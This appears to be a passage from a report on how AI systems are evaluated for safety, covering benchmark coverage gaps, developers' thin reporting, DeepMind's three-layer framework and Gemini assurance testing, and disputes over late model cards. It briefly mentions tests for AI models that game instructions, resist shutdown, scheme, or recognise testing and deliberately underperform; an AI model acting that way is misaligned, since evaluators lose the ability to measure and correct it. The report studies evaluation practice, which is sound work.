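The systems tested in benchmarks may also differ from the products people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that access to web search affects a model's output, and that accuracy scores miss significant differences in performance. It recommends that safety evaluations also cover how consistently a deployed system responds, which sources it uses and whether its safety mechanisms hold. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) introduces an open platform for evaluating effects on people, and says that models with similar capability scores can behave differently and lead to different outcomes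 for their users.

A survey of the most popular benchmarks gives a bleaker but less representative picture. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. But four of the six benchmarks test general knowledge or reasoning and were never meant as safety tests. Six of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued are specialised tests for related tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. *Bench-2-CoP* is therefore a good reason not to rely on popular benchmarks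 alone, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for loss of control.

Even when a test exists, developers may not report any results from it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their model releases and 248 later sources, mostly from independent researchers. It covered the seven impacts of a base system that Solaiman and colleagues had listed, and deliberately left out effects on people and society. On a scale from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result), developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations averaged 2.64.

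Part of that difference comes from how the researchers built the samples. They found independent papers by searching for evaluations of these impacts, so nearly every paper was bound to contain one. Developers' reports entered the sample whether or not they mentioned these impacts. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a report can score well even if the test it describes is poor.

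Changes within a single developer's reports are harder to dismiss. Meta reported detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Across all developers, reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The average score for bias reporting was less steady, dropping to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rising to 1.09 in the third, when the sample contained only 11 models.

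Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Independent researchers can fill some of these gaps by testing a model's bias themselves. But they cannot find out how much energy a company used to train the model, or what it paid the people who labelled the data, unless the company discloses it. Only 8.06% of developers' reports included any information about that labour.

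## Who runs the evaluations: DeepMind's practice and outside responses

Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation according to who is best placed to do it. Companies that build models have the main responsibility for the capability layer, because they know the system and decide how to build it. Application developers, who turn models into products, lead on the human interaction layer. Governments, user groups and other third parties are often in the best position to evaluate systemic impact, since they know fields such as finance or public health and may have access to public data. Governments also have a long-term duty to protect public safety.

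The roles overlap. Independent auditors can test capabilities too, and application developers who adapt a model or change its filters are well placed to test what they changed. One company often has two roles. Google, for example, builds the Gemini models and runs the Gemini app, so it has the main responsibility for two of the three layers.

### Independence and access to data

There is a good case for leaving the evaluation of systemic impact mainly to outsiders. A company that measured its own effect on employment would have an interest in the result, and labour economists already have methods for such studies. Outsiders can also examine many companies' systems together, which is necessary to find out whether writing in general is becoming less varied.

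But outsiders often lack the data. Weidinger and colleagues recognise that application developers may hold proprietary records of how people use a system, which put them in "a key position" to evaluate systemic impact. The call-centre figures from Revelio Labs, for example, do not separate one company's model from another's. Researchers who knew which call centres had adopted which model, and when, could at least compare those centres with similar firms that had not. The proposed division of roles does not require developers to share such records. Privacy is an obstacle to sharing conversations, but a developer could still release totals, such as the number of customer-service firms using its model in each country.

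Shared responsibility also makes it easy for each organisation to wait for another to act. Developers have little commercial reason to go first, as one of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees suggested.

Weidinger and colleagues offer a partial answer by insisting that evaluation must have "real consequences". They want well-staffed teams, separate from the developers, to deliver results in time to influence decisions, and they want companies to be able to delay a release or suspend a system already in use. These conditions would help once somebody has found a problem, but they don't ensure that anybody looks for the widest harms.

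### How DeepMind evaluated Gemini

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, April 2024) described DeepMind's own practice, drawing mainly on the company's work on the Gemini Ultra model. Four of the 19 authors had also co-written the 2023 paper.

Interdisciplinary teams first used research and impact assessments of models in development to try to anticipate harms, while Google DeepMind monitored incidents involving systems already in use. From earlier releases, the evaluators expected people to ask about medical topics, employment and current affairs, so they paid particular attention to those subjects.

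Company policy and outside commitments, including a voluntary pledge to the White House, helped set priorities for the evaluations. The policy for Gemini Ultra covered child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, and harassment. Evaluators normally piloted new tests and revised most of them several times with the model's developers and subject experts. Translating English prompts was not always enough, because many harms take different forms in different cultures. Images also required new tests. In one kind, evaluators show a model a photograph of a person and ask about something the photograph cannot show, such as the person's level of education. A model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

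The finished tests served as both development and assurance evaluations. Model builders could run development evaluations regularly on checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, to see whether the model was improving. Assurance evaluations used prompts that the builders could not see, covered the most critical safety categories, and took place before the company decided whether to release the model.

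This separation is needed because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50 of the 1,000 prompts in a development test, and its builders train it to refuse those 50. If the model learns only to recognise those prompts, its failure rate falls from 5% to zero on the test but stays at 5% on new prompts. A hidden set of prompts would reveal this. It also reduces the risk of data contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data.

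Hidden tests can also lose their value if developers see detailed results and correct the model in response, because the tests then start to guide development. The 2023 paper therefore calls for assurance tests that developers cannot reverse-engineer, and Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues recommend regularly revising adversarial prompts. The 2023 paper also suggests that organisations independent of the developer could run evaluations, which would add credibility and make it easier to keep the tests secret. An assurance team inside Google is separate from the model's developers, but it still works for the company that wants to release the model.

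Evaluators also have to decide when to test. Both papers cite the Collingridge dilemma, from a 1982 book by David Collingridge: a technology is easiest to change early in its development, when people know least about its effects, and harder to change once they understand them. Companies can update software after release, which eases the dilemma somewhat, but an update can't repair some effects, such as users losing the habit of checking answers.

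DeepMind evaluated its models at several points. Early tests can influence training, and later ones can detect unexpected interactions between the model and the products built on it. Product teams then added safety classifiers, released products gradually to trusted testers, ran tests for particular countries or languages, and monitored user feedback.

Many of the tests were automated. One was BBQ, an established benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions to look for bias. The teams also used software that imitated human raters to keep up with the volume of work. Human testers were more flexible, since they could change their approach in response to Gemini's replies. To protect them, the company gave them specialised training, let them opt out, limited their hours and paid them a living wage.

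DeepMind also invited outside organisations to test Gemini Ultra. Outsiders can check internal results and find gaps in them, but they need computing power, help from the company's engineers and early access to the model. That access does not include the usage data needed to study systemic impact.

Before the first Gemini release, the Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior DeepMind experts, met to learn how to interpret the coming assurance results. This was sensible, because people who have already seen a disappointing score may be tempted to argue about what it means. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues report that DeepMind developed new bias tests after reviews of early multimodal models exposed weaknesses in the available ones, but they give no example of an assurance result that delayed or changed a release.

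### Bias and weapons in one programme

The word "holistic" in the title refers largely to the range of risks. Researchers who study established harms, such as bias and breaches of privacy, often work separately from those who study emerging harms, such as help with building biological weapons. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues argue that both groups need much the same methods, infrastructure and institutions.

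This argument is persuasive for the practical work. Bias tests and weapons tests can both leak into training data, and both need evidence that they are valid. In both areas, testers may see disturbing material, and someone has to explain the results to the people deciding on a release.

The argument is weaker when it comes to judging results. If a model produces a stereotype in one answer out of 10,000, a developer might reasonably accept that rate. One usable set of instructions for a biological weapon could be too many. Developers can therefore share testing methods across both kinds of risk, but they still need different thresholds, and for the most severe risks they may prefer the worst-case rule that Shevlane and colleagues proposed. DeepMind's own institutions already reflected the difference in 2024, when a separate AGI Safety Council dealt with extreme risks. (AGI, or artificial general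 intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.)

### The emphasis on model outputs

The 2024 paper describes how the company organised its assurance evaluations and gives lessons from evaluating Gemini, but it includes no test results.

The larger difficulty is that the company's evaluations mostly covered the capability layer, which the 2023 paper had called necessary but insufficient. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues write that they concentrated on "early indicators of potential downstream harm", such as the model's outputs. The teams mostly used fixed benchmarks that graded Gemini's responses automatically. The 2024 paper repeats the 2023 criticism and concludes that the field should "measure what matters, not what is easy to measure".

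The division of work may be part of the explanation. A team responsible for a core model would naturally test that model and leave interaction to the product teams. But Google also makes the products, so the company is still responsible for that work. The two papers are also only about six months apart, and DeepMind had begun evaluating Gemini before the first one appeared. The emphasis on outputs in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the company had abandoned its own framework, and its later reports are a better test of whether it had.

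### What Google publishes now

For the most serious risks, Google DeepMind follows its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of procedures now in version 3.1. The company identifies levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risk without extra safeguards, tests whether models have reached them, and prepares safeguards in advance. It published the first version of the framework in May 2024, a month after the paper on Gemini. Other Google policies cover risks outside the framework's scope.

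Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies this approach to a recent model. It covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for harmful manipulation, with independent external testing in each area. It also covers loss of control, including whether the model cheats or games its instructions. In its weapons assessment, the company considers whether the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Separating development evaluations from assurance evaluations does not protect against this, because the model still has to see the prompts that evaluators hide from its builders.

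Most of these subjects belong mainly to the capability layer. Manipulation is the clearest exception, because research on it at the human interaction layer has become part of how DeepMind tests its models. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in March that its manipulation evaluations, which include the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, provide the foundation for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro. The company had recently added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

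Two other kinds of evidence come closer to systemic impact. The first is about how work is changing within an organisation, since the framework allows a "system" to be that small. The Argon report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. The second is forecasting. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement to estimate the harm that could follow if the model helped someone build a weapon. The company calls such estimates highly uncertain and uses them to decide which scenarios to prioritise. Because they are predictions, they can't replace evidence about what happens after release.

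All of this concerns severe risks, but Google also publishes information on more ordinary ones. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for an image generator, separates development evaluations from assurance evaluations, much as the 2024 paper describes. Development tests looked for violence, hate and sexualised images, and Imagen 4 did about as well as Imagen 3 or better. Specialised teams, working independently of the developers, tested content safety, including child safety, and how the model represents people for the assurance evaluations. Comparing the two models can show that the new one is no worse, but not how often either produces a harmful image or whether that rate is acceptable. According to the card, Google expects more testing as it builds Imagen 4 into products, and evaluators could study users at that stage.

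Google's attention has also shifted towards newer risks, and its 2026 update on responsible AI focuses particularly on those from highly capable models and agents (Google, 2026).

### Disputes over late and thin reports

Outsiders can assess this work only if the company publishes it. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently violating its public commitments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments.

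A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the model had undergone "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release, and that a report was "forthcoming". The company first gave this answer on 2 April, and a week later it still had not published a card.

The critics wanted to see the results, but the company's reply, which used the vocabulary of the 2024 paper, only assured them that it had run the tests. Goodhart's law is a good reason to keep assurance prompts secret but a much weaker reason to withhold the results, since a developer cannot easily train a model to pass a hidden test using only a summary of its score.

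When Google did publish the card, Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, found it meagre and worrisome. Google said it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston replied that this might leave out versions of a model adapted for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. His objection follows from the principle that safety depends on context. Fortune also reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

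By July, Google's reporting compared less badly with that of other companies. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, set out what seven companies had disclosed. On biological and chemical risks, it credited Google with quantitative results and moderate detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rated Anthropic higher for Claude 4 Opus, with more than ten evaluations, and found that DeepSeek had reported nothing on these risks for R1. The comparison is informative about dangerous capabilities but wasn't meant to measure how well companies study ordinary users or society.

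Google was quicker with Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September and said it would be available soon. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's public index, dates the Argon card 13 October, and the long safety report also appeared that month. Google released another member of the family, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Bankston's question about model families still matters, because the Argon results alone could not establish that Carbon is safe.

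### How others have used the framework

Google DeepMind (2023) announced the three-layer framework on 19 October 2023, shortly before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the company's response to the summit to 27 October in its entry *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)*. The company presented its views on evaluation to researchers and governments at almost the same time, although the dates do not show that it timed the paper for the summit.

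Some early coverage mainly described the proposal for a wider audience. For instance, McKay's *Google DeepMind Proposes Framework for Social and Ethical AI Risk Assessment* explained the three layers and why context matters. Solaiman and colleagues only cited the framework and kept their own scheme.

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, published an article that applies the three layers to malicious code, radicalisation, and the planning of attacks with weapons. For example, a capability test might show that a model can write extremist messages. The article also recommends that evaluators study the people who might use such a model, including their preferences, their readiness to adopt new technology, and how their groups work. This is useful because an extremist group that distrusts chatbots may gain little from a capable one.

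However, the article changes what the third layer covers. Weidinger and colleagues use it mainly for a system's effects on society, whereas CREST uses it for conditions in society that could make misuse more or less dangerous, such as demographic change or people's growing dependence on AI. The original framework allows for AI systems and society to influence each other, but an evaluator would need different evidence for each direction. CREST also gives the 2023 survey's figures for human interaction and systemic impact the wrong way round. The article adopts the framework to organise questions but contains no new measurements.

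Studies that only resemble the framework's approach are weaker evidence of its influence. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 4 Opus included a trial of whether the model helped people to acquire biological weapons, and Hong and colleagues also compared people working with and without AI. Both studies fit the human interaction layer well. But researchers were running controlled trials with people long before 2023, and anyone worried about weapons has an obvious reason to test whether a model helps people build them.
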